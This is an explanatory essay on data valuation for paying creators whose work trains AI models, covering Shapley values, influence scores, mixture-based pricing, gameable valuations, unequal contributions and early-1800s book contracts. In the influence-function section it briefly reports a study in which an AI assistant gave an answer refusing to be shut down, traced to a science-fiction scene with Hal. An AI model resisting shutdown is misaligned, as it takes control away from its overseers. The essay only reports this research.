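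## Can contributions be measured well enough to pay on?

Any payment that depends on value, whether a royalty, a threshold share or a collective's unequal division, needs a measure of what each work added. Usage logs can supply a rough measure for grounding, but for training it has to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues' royalty model assumes such estimates are available. Methods for estimating how much a piece of training data added to a model are called data valuation.

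### The Data Shapley value

The obvious method, called leave-one-out, is to train a model with and without a dataset and treat the difference in performance as the dataset's value. This fails when two datasets are copies of each other. Removing either one changes nothing while the other remains, so both score zero, even though losing both would make the model worse.

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed a better measure in 2019, motivated partly by the question of whether companies should pay people a "data dividend", according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. They adapted a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley had devised in the 1950s for dividing the gains from cooperation. The Data Shapley value is a dataset's average marginal effect over all the groups of data it could join. For dataset *i* among *n* datasets, it is

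φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every group of datasets that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of datasets in the group, and v(S) is the worth of a model trained on that group. The factorials weight the groups so that the result equals the average amount *i* adds when the datasets arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose archive A would make a model worth $60. Archive B is an exact copy of A. Archive C covers a different subject and adds $30 whatever else the developer has. The table shows what each archive adds in each order.

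| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Average | $30 | $30 | $30 |

Whichever copy arrives first adds the whole $60, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each gets $30. The three values add up to the full $90, whereas leave-one-out would give C $30 and the copies nothing. Shapley's rule is the only one that always pays out the full value, pays interchangeable contributors equally, pays nothing for data that never changes the result, and lets people add up values from separate tasks.

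It can still reward cheating. Suppose C overlaps with A, so that C alone is worth $60 but the two together are still worth $90. A and C then get $45 each. If A's owner registers the same archive again under another name, her two copies get $25 each and C's share falls to $40, so she gains $5 without supplying anything new.

Computation is the bigger obstacle. Three datasets form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and 20 form more than a million. For 1,000 works, the number of groups has 302 digits. Researchers therefore randomly sample the orders in which works could be added, but even 64 orders of 1,000 works could require 64,000 training runs.

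### Influence scores

An influence score avoids retraining. It estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight. For a training passage *z* and a test question *q*, the standard estimate of the change in the model's error on *q* is

− ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the model's error on the passage responds to a small change in each of the model's internal numbers. The gradient ∇L(q) is the same list for the question. If the same changes reduce both errors, training on the passage helps with the question, and the result is negative. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the error as the internal numbers change together. Its inverse turns a push in some direction into an estimate of where the model would end up.

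For a model with eight billion internal numbers, H has 64 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute it in full. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a rough substitute for H and compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves how similar two gradients are. This let them score all 365 million passages used to train a model of that size. They also scaled every compressed gradient to the same length, which stops a few extreme passages from topping every search. But this discards information that matters for payment, because a gradient's length shows how strongly the passage pushed the model.

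A method that looks good in a small test can also fail at scale. Chang and colleagues re-ran an earlier method on the task of finding the sentence behind a fact. On a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always ranks first, it scored 0.401 when it had to reject about 300 wrong sentences per question and 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million.

They also found that the passages that most affect a model's answer often don't state the fact, and that an ordinary word-matching search was better at finding the passages that did. Many influential passages instead strengthened the model's general expectations, for example about common names or the kind of answer a question usually has. The passages that stated a fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more as models and their training data grew. Suppose a reporter is the only person to have written down where a small college is,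 and a thousand other pages teach the model how people usually describe colleges. If payments were based on influence scores, most of the money might go to the thousand pages, and contributors could reasonably disagree about whether that is right.

Newer methods mostly aim to reduce computation. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes compressing gradients faster, using values from a much simpler model, and prompting a language model to guess the scores.

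Another shortcut is to measure the data's effect on a small model and assume that a large one would respond the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different mixtures of text and tested them on six tasks. Models with 57 million parameters generally ranked the mixtures much as a 760-million-parameter model did, with 175 times less computing. The agreement was consistently strong on four tasks and weaker on the other two, both question-answering tests. The largest model was small by commercial standards because the researchers lacked the computing resources to train a bigger one.

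Their results for individual examples are less encouraging. Using image classifiers, they added up the scores of the training examples in random subsets and checked how well the totals predicted the behaviour of models trained on those subsets. A perfect prediction would be rated 1. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, predictions based on the largest model's scores reached only 0.21, and those based on models up to 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. Using a smaller model therefore loses little accuracy, but accuracy is low even with the largest one. Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in training, which no scoring method can predict.

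### Pricing whole sources at once

If whole collections are easier to measure than single documents, a developer could price the collections. Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, call existing valuation techniques impractical and propose using two things that developers already produce. The data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends different kinds of text, indicates their relative value. Scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing, help show how much of the model's value comes from data.

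For example, suppose we estimate from scaling laws and sales records that 1% more data would raise a model's revenue by 0.2%. In a textbook competitive market, data would then earn 20% of revenue, or $200 million if the model brings in $1 billion. If journalism makes up 10% of the training data, news publishers as a group would get $20 million.

The mixture is informative because a developer has a reason to get it right. If one more word of journalism would help the model more than one more word of social media, the developer should keep adding journalism until one more word of either would help equally. At that point, paying the same rate for every word in the mixture pays each source in line with what its last word added. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, by researchers at Apple, shows that developers can use a few small training runs to predict the best proportions for a much larger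 run.

But a small source can run out. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* finds that a developer can repeat scarce material 15 to 20 times, depending on the amount of material, the computing budget and the size of the model. A collection of one billion words, repeated 20 times, fills 2% of a one-trillion-word training run and 1% of a run twice as long. If owners were paid by their share of the run, and data's share of revenue stayed the same, the longer run would halve their payment, even though their collection might be the most useful part of the mixture.

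Scaling laws predict a model's error, which must still be translated into dollars because a developer earns nothing from low error itself. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that many common scaling laws also treat equal amounts of data as equally good. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still list how data fits into models of production as an unsettled research question.

The method also measures contributions only by kind of contributor. A collective could use it to divide money between journalists and novelists, but not to identify which ten of a thousand novels were hits. Like other royalties, payments tied to the mixture would give a developer a reason to use less of whatever it had to pay for.

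A 2021 Anthropic memo, disclosed in the lawsuit over pirated books, proposed giving data producers a stake in a model in proportion to their contributions. According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme. RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded, blames competition, since no company can afford to pay for data that its rivals use for free.

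### How far one person's payment can move

Even a developer with unlimited computing would have to decide how to define v(S), the worth of a model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, tested how much that decision matters. A semivalue, such as the Shapley value or leave-one-out, is any measure that averages a data point's marginal effects over groups of data.

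They used simple statistical models on five prediction tasks, favouring datasets about medical and social outcomes. For each task they changed one choice that has no effect on the final model. The choice was how to treat groups too small to train on, whether to score numerical predictions by their average squared error or its square root, or how heavily to penalise a false alarm relative to the reward for a correct detection. They varied this last ratio only from 1 to 1.5.

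In the three-archive example, the payments depend on how the valuer treats small groups. A valuer might reasonably decide that a single archive is too little to train on and count every one-archive model as worthless. The final model is still worth $90, but A and B now get $25 each and C gets $40, a third more than before. A widely used software package ignores groups of fewer than five data points by default, so an analyst can make this choice without noticing.

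In the credit dataset, the rule for small groups could change the median data point's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments changed by up to 15 times the average. Among the thousand works, a change of five times the average would be about $2,750, which is 55 times what an ordinary contributor should get but about 5.5% of a hit's $50,000.

Someone who wants to favour particular contributors can exploit this. Diehl and Wilson give algorithms that search the defensible options for the one that pays a chosen group most. The search takes little computation beyond the valuation itself, and the result would look like a neutral calculation. Other semivalues solve only part of the problem. Leave-one-out ignores small groups entirely, but it pays nothing for copies. The Banzhaf value, which gives every group equal weight, was much steadier than the Shapley value when the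 treatment of small groups changed, but about as unstable when the scoring changed.

These experiments are small enough to run on a laptop, so the exact figures may not hold for language models. Language model developers still face the same choice, because they have to decide whether writing good code counts for more than answering medical questions. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) proposes a new valuation method but cautions that the method's scores depend on the task, the model and the metric, and could mislead if used for pricing without human oversight.

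### Samples, tokens and prices

Another source of error is chance variation in which data is sampled. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) consider hospitals that each hold a million patient records but share only 500 at a time for privacy. Each batch of 500 gives a different Shapley value, so they estimate the average and variance of these values.

In one of their small examples, three providers have values of 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 with one set of samples and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 with another. The second provider goes from last to first although its records are the same. Averaging over many rounds of sampling reduces this error. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the typical error. A contract could therefore pay on the average of many rounds, but the parties would still have to decide how to score the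 model.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, try to turn several measures into one price. Their formula is

price = base rate × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines a quality rating of the text, a leave-one-out result, an influence score and a Shapley value. The number β sets how much the score raises the price. At a β of 1 and a base rate of $1 per 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), a book of 100,000 tokens costs between $100 and $200, depending on its score. The best book can therefore cost at most twice as much as the worst of the same length. Paying a hit 1,000 times as much as an ordinary book would require a β of at least 999, and nearly the whole price would then depend on the score.

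The test of the score used only 12 training examples for each of three kinds of task, and a very simple model in place of a language model. Xu and colleagues ranked the data sources by each measure and compared the rankings with the gain from including each source. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings match, and −1 means that they are reversed. Leave-one-out scored 0.99, but the benchmark was also a leave-one-out result from the same simple model, so the agreement is close to circular. The Shapley value scored −0.04 and the influence score −0.93. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the influence result to the very small sample, but anyone who had paid on that score would have paid the least useful sources most.

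### Royalties on generated pictures

The clearest demonstration of a Shapley royalty is *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which divides the income from each picture that a model generates. It values a group of artists by the log probability that a model trained on that group's work would produce the same picture. It then calculates each artist's Shapley value, replaces negative values with zero, and divides the money in proportion.

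They started with a model trained on the WikiArt collection without its paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. Four artists give only 16 combinations, so sampling is unnecessary. The method gave the largest share to the painter whose style a picture was in, and divided the money among the painters involved when a picture blended styles. It gave similar results for four companies' logos. On text, it gave the most credit for a medical abstract to a collection of medical abstracts, and a negative value to a collection of European Parliament proceedings.

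For pictures unrelated to any of the four owners, the shares were almost equal. Wang and colleagues regard this as a strength because no owner gets too much. But the shares always add up to 100%, so four owners who each contributed almost nothing would each collect a quarter of the royalty. A more sensible scheme would pay out less when the copyrighted data made little difference.

They expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, because a very small contributor's share would be tiny and noisy. For a service with millions of daily transactions, they suggest scoring a small fraction of them and scaling up the result.

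Few public data deals pay creators a share yet, but research has advanced. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric Shapley value for AI systems that people build in stages, where some contributors process material that others supplied. In the archive example, if everyone agrees that B came from A, a valuer can average only over the orders in which A arrives first. A then gets $60 and B gets nothing. This is fairer to an original author, but it requires a reliable record of who copied whom.

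Even a good estimate of value may make a poor price. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) considers owners whose costs of collecting and sharing data differ and are known only to them. *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, which develops the same argument, shows that leave-one-out and Data Shapley payments don't make owners report those costs honestly. It recommends a rule from auction theory instead. If a developer would have taken an owner's data at any asking price up to $80, it pays her $80 whether she asked for $20 or $70, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But the rule doesn't pay owners in proportion to what they added.

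### What error a payment can bear

Researchers developed most of these methods to choose training data, a task that tolerates mistakes. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select text for a larger one, which performed much better than a model trained on random text, even though scores of this kind predict individual outcomes weakly. If a developer wrongly discards one of two similar articles, its model barely changes, but the author of the discarded article loses the whole payment. In Diehl and Wilson's experiments, 2% to 5% of data points moved into or out of the bottom tenth depending on how the researchers scored the model. This is a nuisance for a developer filtering a million documents, but if each document had a different author, the choice of scoring method would determine whether 20,000 to 50,000 people were paid.

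The effect of measurement error also depends on how unequal the works are. Suppose a collective measures each of the thousand works with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1,000. That is very accurate for a hit worth $100,000 but useless for an ordinary work worth $100, and about 46% of the ordinary works get a negative score. If the collective replaces the negative scores with zero, the ordinary works' average score rises from $100 to about $451, because the lowest scores go up while the overestimates stay the same. Dividing the contributors' $549,500 in proportion to these scores would then pay each hit about $38,000 instead of $50,000. Ordinary contributors with a score of zero would get nothing, and the others would get about $317 on average, mostly by luck.

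A threshold share is much less sensitive to the same error. The collective could pay everyone a flat $50 and add half of any measured value above $5,000. An ordinary work would have about a one in two million chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, and a hit would earn about $47,550. The collective would need to identify the exceptional works, but not to know what ordinary ones are worth. This depends on hits being as distinct as in the example and on a measure that doesn't miss them.

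### Who checks the measure

As with revenue, the developer that owes the money also keeps the records. Xu and colleagues propose a ledger in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor could confirm that the records were intact but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, not that the developer had done the calculation correctly. The auditor also could not tell from the ledger whether the developer had tried 20 ways of scoring the model and recorded the one that led to the lowest payments.

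An article in Tech Policy Press proposes auditing only what goes into training, which avoids having to measure contributions. Developers would document every source they used, and employees who reported unauthorised use would receive rewards. These records would be much easier to check than a Shapley value, but they would show only that a developer used a work, so they would support equal payments or payments by length. Even a list of works may be hard to compile. Joe Mullin, opposing a Californian bill that would require one, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that the necessary copyright information often doesn't exist and that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works.

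Supporters of royalties can reply that music use has never been measured perfectly either. Collecting societies such as ASCAP have long paid songwriters partly based on samples of radio broadcasts, and Wang and colleagues' plan to score a fraction of transactions is similar. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, thinks an equivalent of ASCAP for language models would fail because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an output. In his view, it would mainly pay large rightsholders that already have deals.

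Sag's objection is strong for training. A radio station either played a song or did not, so a larger sample brings the estimate closer to a real count. A Shapley value compares models that were mostly never trained, and someone must still choose how to score them, however large the sample. The objection is weaker for grounding, where the developer's logs record real events.

Music societies do make arbitrary choices, however, such as how much a theme tune should earn compared with a featured song, which no measurement could settle. Songwriters can accept such rules because the society sets them in advance and applies them to everyone, and because the radio station that pays does not choose them. A collective for AI could do the same by fixing the test questions, the scoring and the treatment of small groups before it calculated anyone's share. Diehl and Wilson suggest something similar, in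 which the people affected agree on the specification or a regulator narrows the permitted choices.

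## How unequal are contributions to a model?

The example of the thousand works assumes that 1% of them hold 91% of the value. Songs and athletes are often that unequal in value, but training data may not be. A listener chooses one song over another, whereas a model learns from all its training data, and thousands of documents may teach it the same thing.

The inequality may also depend on whether we compare passages, authors or publishers. A passage can matter a lot to one answer even if its author's work as a whole adds no more than anyone else's. Contracts pay authors and publishers, but the best measurements so far are of passages.

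### Passages and single questions

Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the first large measurement in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used influence scores to estimate how much each of more than five million training passages raised the probability of a particular answer from models with up to 52 billion parameters. They then fitted several distributions to the 500 highest scores. For most questions, a power law like the Pareto distribution fitted best.

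The paper's exponents describe the density, meaning how common each level of influence is, so the tail index is the exponent minus one. The printed formula omits this subtraction, but the paper's statements about which averages are infinite require it. The table gives the three questions with the heaviest tails. Its last column shows the share of total influence that the top 1% of passages would have if the whole distribution were Pareto.

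| Question | Reported exponent | Tail index | Top 1% share if fully Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2.1 | 1.1 | 66% |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 1.28 | 37% |
| Water | 2.57 | 1.57 | 19% |

All three tail indices are between 1 and 2, so the mean is finite but the variance is not. For most of the other questions, the tail index is roughly between 2 and 4, so the variance is finite too. None of these indices is as low as 1, the level at which pooling would benefit even people who don't mind risk.

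Grosse and colleagues also measured concentration directly in a model with 22 billion parameters. The top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. The researchers call this measure crude because it ignores passages that made the answer less likely, and they suspect it understates the concentration.

The next table divides the contributors' $549,500 as if works were as unequal as these passages, and gives the certainty equivalent of a royalty for a contributor with $20,000 in savings.

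| Share of the top 1% | Each of the ten hits | Each of the other 990 | Worth of the royalty to the cautious contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $6,594 | $488 | $542 |
| 52% | $28,574 | $266 | $444 |
| 91% (original example) | $50,000 | $50 | $302 |

At either measured share, the contributor would turn down the flat $400 that looked attractive in the original example. The buyer could still offer a little more than $444 or $542, but at 12% the insurance is worth only about $8 to the contributor. The case for a lump sum as insurance therefore depends on inequality being close to the level in that example.

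A passage can also rank far above the rest and still have little effect. An influence of 0.1 raises the probability of an answer by about 11%, and higher influences were rare. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability by 2.7, but no passage had one for any of the eight questions that Grosse and colleagues plotted. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many passages together.

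The scores are estimates that the researchers did not check by retraining the large models. They cover only some of the model's layers and a fraction of its training data, so they probably miss some of the most influential passages.

### From one question to all of them

A licence fee should reflect a work's effect on every answer, and different works matter for different questions. When Grosse and colleagues looked for the source of an answer in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew. For a question about measuring inflation, one highly influential passage was an economics exercise.

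Suppose there are 100 works and 100 equally common questions, and each work is the only source for the answer to a different question. Each answer depends entirely on one work, yet all 100 works are worth the same. If one work were instead the main source for all 100 answers, the works' overall values would be as unequal as their influence on each answer.

Real data is somewhere in between. Suppose a work's influence on each question is an independent draw from a Pareto distribution with a tail index α between 1 and 2. Over N questions, the typical gap between a work's total and the average total, as a fraction of that average, shrinks in proportion to

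N^(1/α − 1)

With an index of 1.5, the gap is about 22 times smaller after 10,000 questions than after one. With an index of 1.1, it is only 2.3 times smaller. Real influences are not independent, because a chemistry textbook helps with many chemistry questions, so the gap would shrink more slowly. Some questions also earn the developer far more than others, which would favour the works that influence the answers to those questions.

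Grouping passages by author can also make contributions more equal. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 49 passages of 2,048 tokens, a common length in training. If the most influential 1% of passages were scattered at random, about 39% of such books would contain at least one. Books containing one would be rare only if the influential passages were clustered in a few books.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score each passage by how much closer its training step brings the model's parameters to their final values, so the score doesn't depend on choosing a question. They apply this method to 18 versions of an openly published family of models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

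Researchers sampled 1,000 passages at each stage of training and sorted them into fifths by how hard they were for a trained model to predict. If all passages contributed equally, each fifth would account for 20% of the total contribution. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth's share rose to about 25% and the easiest fifth's fell to about 15%. The shares were more even in the early and late stages.

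These differences are small, but each is an average over 200 passages, which would hide a few extreme passages. A sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including even one passage from the top 0.01%, where Grosse and colleagues found a power law. Nishida and colleagues did not fit a tail, so their results neither confirm nor rule out hits.

Their measure also depends on the chosen end point. When they replaced the final model with a much earlier one, the ranking of passages changed markedly. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology contributed relatively more later. When they scored passages by their effect on one subject, the pattern depended heavily on the subject.

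### What theory predicts for many sources

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) derives how one source's Data Shapley value changes as more sources join. It represents each document as a list of numbers and a collection as the average of its documents' lists. A model's performance then depends smoothly on that average, so a small change in the mix of data changes performance only slightly.

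Suppose an author with three works joins *k* other authors who have two works each on average. When *k* is large, her works make up about 3/(2k) of the collection, so they move its average by about that fraction of the distance between her writing and everyone else's. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of authors already present. Averaging over all these cases gives, for *I* sources,

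value ≈ (n / n̄) × c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

Here *n* is the number of works the source holds and n̄ is the average number per source. The term *c* measures how usefully the source's works differ from the average. The sum in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of *I*, so the value shrinks roughly in proportion to (log I)/I. The last factor is about 0.0075 with 1,000 sources and 0.000014 with a million, 520 times smaller.

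In this model, an author with a few works can expect a small value, proportional to how many works she has and how usefully they differ from the rest. Writing more of what everyone else writes adds little. The formula compares each source with the average, so *c* can be negative, and its average across all sources, weighted by size, is zero. For an author whose work is typical, the main term is therefore close to zero, and her value depends on smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

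The theorem can't show that data has no hits, because its assumptions exclude them. They limit how many works any source can hold, how extreme a document can be and how quickly performance can change. Together, these limits cap every source's value at a fixed multiple of (log I)/I, which rules out a Pareto tail.

Real data could break the assumptions in several ways. If some sources are vastly larger than others, as a news archive is compared with one novelist, their values will be just as unequal even if every document is equally useful. One collection could give a model a rare skill, so that its performance on a task jumps from failure to success instead of changing smoothly. A one-page secret, such as an unpublished manufacturing method, could be worth a lot to a buyer.

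The model also assumes that sources are independent, but newspapers often rewrite the same agency reports. It treats performance as depending only on the mix of data, so doubling every kind of text would bring no improvement, whereas real models do improve with more data. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions leave out many practical cases, especially those with complex training. They tested the formula only on artificial data, with up to 3,500 sources of one to 50 documents each.

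### People and organisations

Contributions differ widely in smaller prediction tasks. In *Whose Data, Whose Value?*, Nielsen (2024) collects several examples to argue that lawmakers should stop treating data as a uniform raw material like oil.

In the original Data Shapley paper, Ghorbani and Zou used patient records from 22 British health centres to predict cancer and found that the records from Nottingham made predictions of colon cancer worse. Age was the strongest predictor nationally, but in Nottingham the patients with colon cancer were not noticeably older than the healthy ones. Nothing was wrong with the records, but they came from an unusual group of patients and might have helped with a different task.

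Data from any one of Chicago's 15 largest taxi companies was enough to predict citywide demand with more than 96% accuracy. Combining every company's data raised this only to about 98%, so their data was close to interchangeable. But when researchers predicted demand in individual districts, some companies' data was worth hundreds or thousands of times more than others', and some made the predictions worse. The amount of data a company held was a poor guide to how much that data was worth.

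The same companies' contributions were therefore almost equal on an easy task and extremely unequal on a hard one. This could matter for AI, since developers increasingly look for data that helps with tasks their models still fail. But neither example involves a language model, and 15 or 22 sources are too few to show whether a distribution has a heavy tail.

Nielsen also imagines Reddit sharing its licence income with its users. Some might deserve ten or a thousand times as much as others, and some might have made the data worse. She notes that there is no substantial research on how Shapley values are distributed across individual data points.

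Market prices vary much less than these computed values. One broker that Nielsen cites charged $85 for a list of gun owners and $65 for the same number of affluent older people. A seller who looked only at such prices would conclude that data is fairly uniform in value. The value of data also varies widely between buyers. Nielsen cites an economic model in which the same financial data is worth $10 to one firm and more than $1 million to another, so data that is very valuable to one developer may be ordinary to another.

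A publisher that knows its archive is valuable still has to divide the money among its writers. In *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, Si and Pei (2024) give a way to test whether a few items account for most of the value. If Alice's data has a higher Shapley value than Brittany's, they look for the smallest set of Alice's records that would reverse the ranking if she gave them to Brittany. Alice's lead comes from a few exceptional records if a handful is enough, but her data is better overall if it takes half her collection. Finding the exact set is too slow for large collections, so they use an approximation.

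### Books

Books are closer to the works that contributors license. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) examined Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that at least one major developer used for training. For 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, they hid a name in short passages and asked AI models to supply it.

Famous books are more likely to be in Books3, and models also learn about them from other sources. To separate the effect of inclusion from that of fame, Jia and Nagaraj used the fact that Books3 contains unusually many books from a few years in the early 2010s. This works if a book's year of publication affects recall only through its chance of being in Books3. They estimated that inclusion raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 23% and GPT-4o's by 21%, relative to each model's average. The gains for larger Llama, Claude and Gemini models were between 7%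 and 9%, and a small Llama model had no gain.

The effect was larger for less popular books, probably because reviews, summaries and quotations elsewhere had already taught the models about the popular ones. For the most popular books, inclusion seemed to reduce accuracy, a result that Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. As training data, a bestseller may therefore be no more useful than an ordinary book, and an obscure book may add more because nothing else replaces it.

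Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that supplying a missing name tests memorisation, which gives almost no evidence of whether a model has become better at translating or summarising. That is a fair objection to using the 21% to 23% gains as a price. The results are still useful evidence that substitutes reduce what a particular book adds. But they are averages over groups of books, so they can't show whether a few books matter far more than the rest.

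How much of a book a model can reproduce varies enormously. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025) reports that the model had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey. The Harry Potter figure is more than 300 times as high. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the underlying study, told Understanding AI he had expected a level of one or two percent.

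This inequality is the reverse of Jia and Nagaraj's. A model probably memorises Harry Potter because so many websites quote it, which is also why removing one copy would change little. Payments based on memorised text would favour J.K. Rowling, while payments based on what each book added to the model might favour Kadrey.

In the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta argued that single books are worth almost nothing for training. According to a magazine report quoted by Vincent, a computer scientist who studies the value of data, Meta's expert witness testified that one book changed the model's performance on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which the expert called "no different from noise". The federal court in Northern California ruled largely for Meta, although the judge also wrote that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its data.

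The 0.06% figure is a limit on what Meta's test could detect, and it is too high to settle whether hits exist. If a model earns $1 billion and revenue rises in proportion to performance, a 0.06% change in performance is worth $600,000. The test could not have distinguished a hit worth $100,000, which would change performance by 0.01%, from an ordinary work worth $100, which would change it by 0.00001%.

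Each book can also have a tiny effect even when the books together have a large one, because similar novels can substitute for one another, as the copied archives did.

### Paid expert data

Developers pay specialists to write problems, solutions and judgments for the later stages of training, after a model has learned from general text. Each contribution probably matters more there, because the collections are much smaller and the developer chooses them to fix particular weaknesses. In Tamine and colleagues' formula, a source has about 24 times as much weight when there are 20 sources as when there are 1,000, although the formula is only approximate for so few sources.

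A small collection of examples can matter as a group. In the 2023 *LIMA* experiment, researchers at Meta and several universities taught a model with 65 billion parameters to answer requests using only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The examples were not solely responsible for this result, because most of the model's knowledge came from its earlier training on ordinary text.

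It is much less clear whether some experts' examples are worth far more than others'. Grosse and colleagues studied only the first stage of training and list the later stages as a gap. Experts often follow the same instructions, which makes their work easier to replace and should make its value less unequal. An expert who shows a model a method that nobody else supplied could be an exception. If such experts exist, an hourly wage pays them the same as everyone else.

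### How to test for hits

Researchers have fitted a power-law tail only to the contributions of individual passages to single questions. In some small prediction tasks, some sources contribute hundreds or thousands of times more than others, but nobody has published a tail index for the contributions of authors, publishers or paid experts across everything a large model does.

A developer could largely settle how unequal contributions are by retraining its model without certain authors' work. It would first estimate each author's total influence over a broad set of questions, weighted by how much each kind of use earns. It would then retrain the model without the top 1% of authors, and again without a random 1% of similar size. In the thousand-work example, removing the ten hits would lose 91% of the value, while removing ten random works would lose 1% on average. If both removals did about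 the same damage, there would be little reason to design contracts around hits.

The developer would have to measure the damage on questions it had not used to rank the authors. Otherwise some authors would reach the top 1% by luck, and the test would exaggerate the inequality. The developer should also try several ways of weighting the questions, since an author might be among the top contributors to a coding assistant but an ordinary contributor to a general chatbot.

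Measuring the effect of removing a group takes far fewer training runs than testing authors one at a time. If random differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.06% and a book improves performance by 0.01%, the developer would need about 650 runs with the book and 650 without it for the effect to be three times the standard error. Removing 1,000 such books together would lower performance by 10% if their effects added up, and a single pair of runs would be enough to detect that.

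Paid expert data is probably the best place to start measuring how unequal contributions are, because one extra full training run of a large model is expensive. Expert data is used in the later stages of training, which usually take less computing, and the developer already knows who wrote each example. With 100 experts, the developer could repeat those stages without each expert's data in turn, and then without the data from the best few experts together.

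Developers may not want to publish the results. In an article reposted by newscontroller (2025), Vincent told a reporter that doing so could undermine AI companies' arguments in copyright cases. A finding that a few authors account for much of a model's value would help those authors in court and give them reason to ask for more than a flat fee.

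## Book and music publishing: what happened when buy-outs met hits?

Nobody outside an AI company can see which contributions to a model have become hits, but book publishers, and later record labels, have counted sales for more than two centuries. They have used most of the same kinds of contract, and for some works we know both what the creator accepted and what happened next.

### Novelists in Walter Scott's time

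In *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, MacGarvie and Moser (2015) collected British publishers' payments for 207 works of fiction from 1800 to 1829. The data cover 105 authors and 11 publishers, but one firm, Longman, published 133 of the titles.

For 108 titles, the author received only a lump sum. The publisher took over the copyright, paid for printing and distribution, and kept whatever the book earned. For 86 titles, the author received only a share of the profits, nearly always half. For the other 13, the author received both.

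Amelia Opie tried each form with Longman. In 1806 she sold the copyright of *Simple Tales* for £400. In 1813 she published *Tales of Real Life* on half profits, which paid her £272 by the following January and another £141 over the next 20 years. Her total from the second book was almost the same as the lump sum for the first, but it took two decades to arrive.

In 1814 Parliament extended copyright from 28 years to the author's lifetime, if that was longer. The table shows the payments before and after, in pounds of 1800. A working man earned about £24 that year.

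| | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lump sum | £176 | £670 |
| Average lump sum, leaving out Walter Scott | £174 | £371 |
| Median lump sum | £112 | £362 |
| Average income from profit sharing alone | £124 | £181 |
| Median income from profit sharing alone | £48 | £46 |

Lump sums rose steeply, while the typical author on half profits gained nothing. MacGarvie and Moser don't claim that the law caused the rise, because they have no comparison group of books that the law didn't affect.

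The two groups of authors also differed from the start, because Longman paid lump sums to authors whose sales it trusted. In 1827 it told the novelist Anna Bray that her last book had not sold well enough for it to buy the copyright of the next one, but that it would gladly divide the profits. She made £26 from the earlier book and £15 from the new one. Lump sums therefore did not work as the insurance described earlier, since a beginner who badly needed a sure payment was the least likely to get one. Half profits gave beginners some protection, because Longman absorbed the loss when a book failed. Ten of its titles lost an average of £21 each, and their authors received no money but did not owe any.

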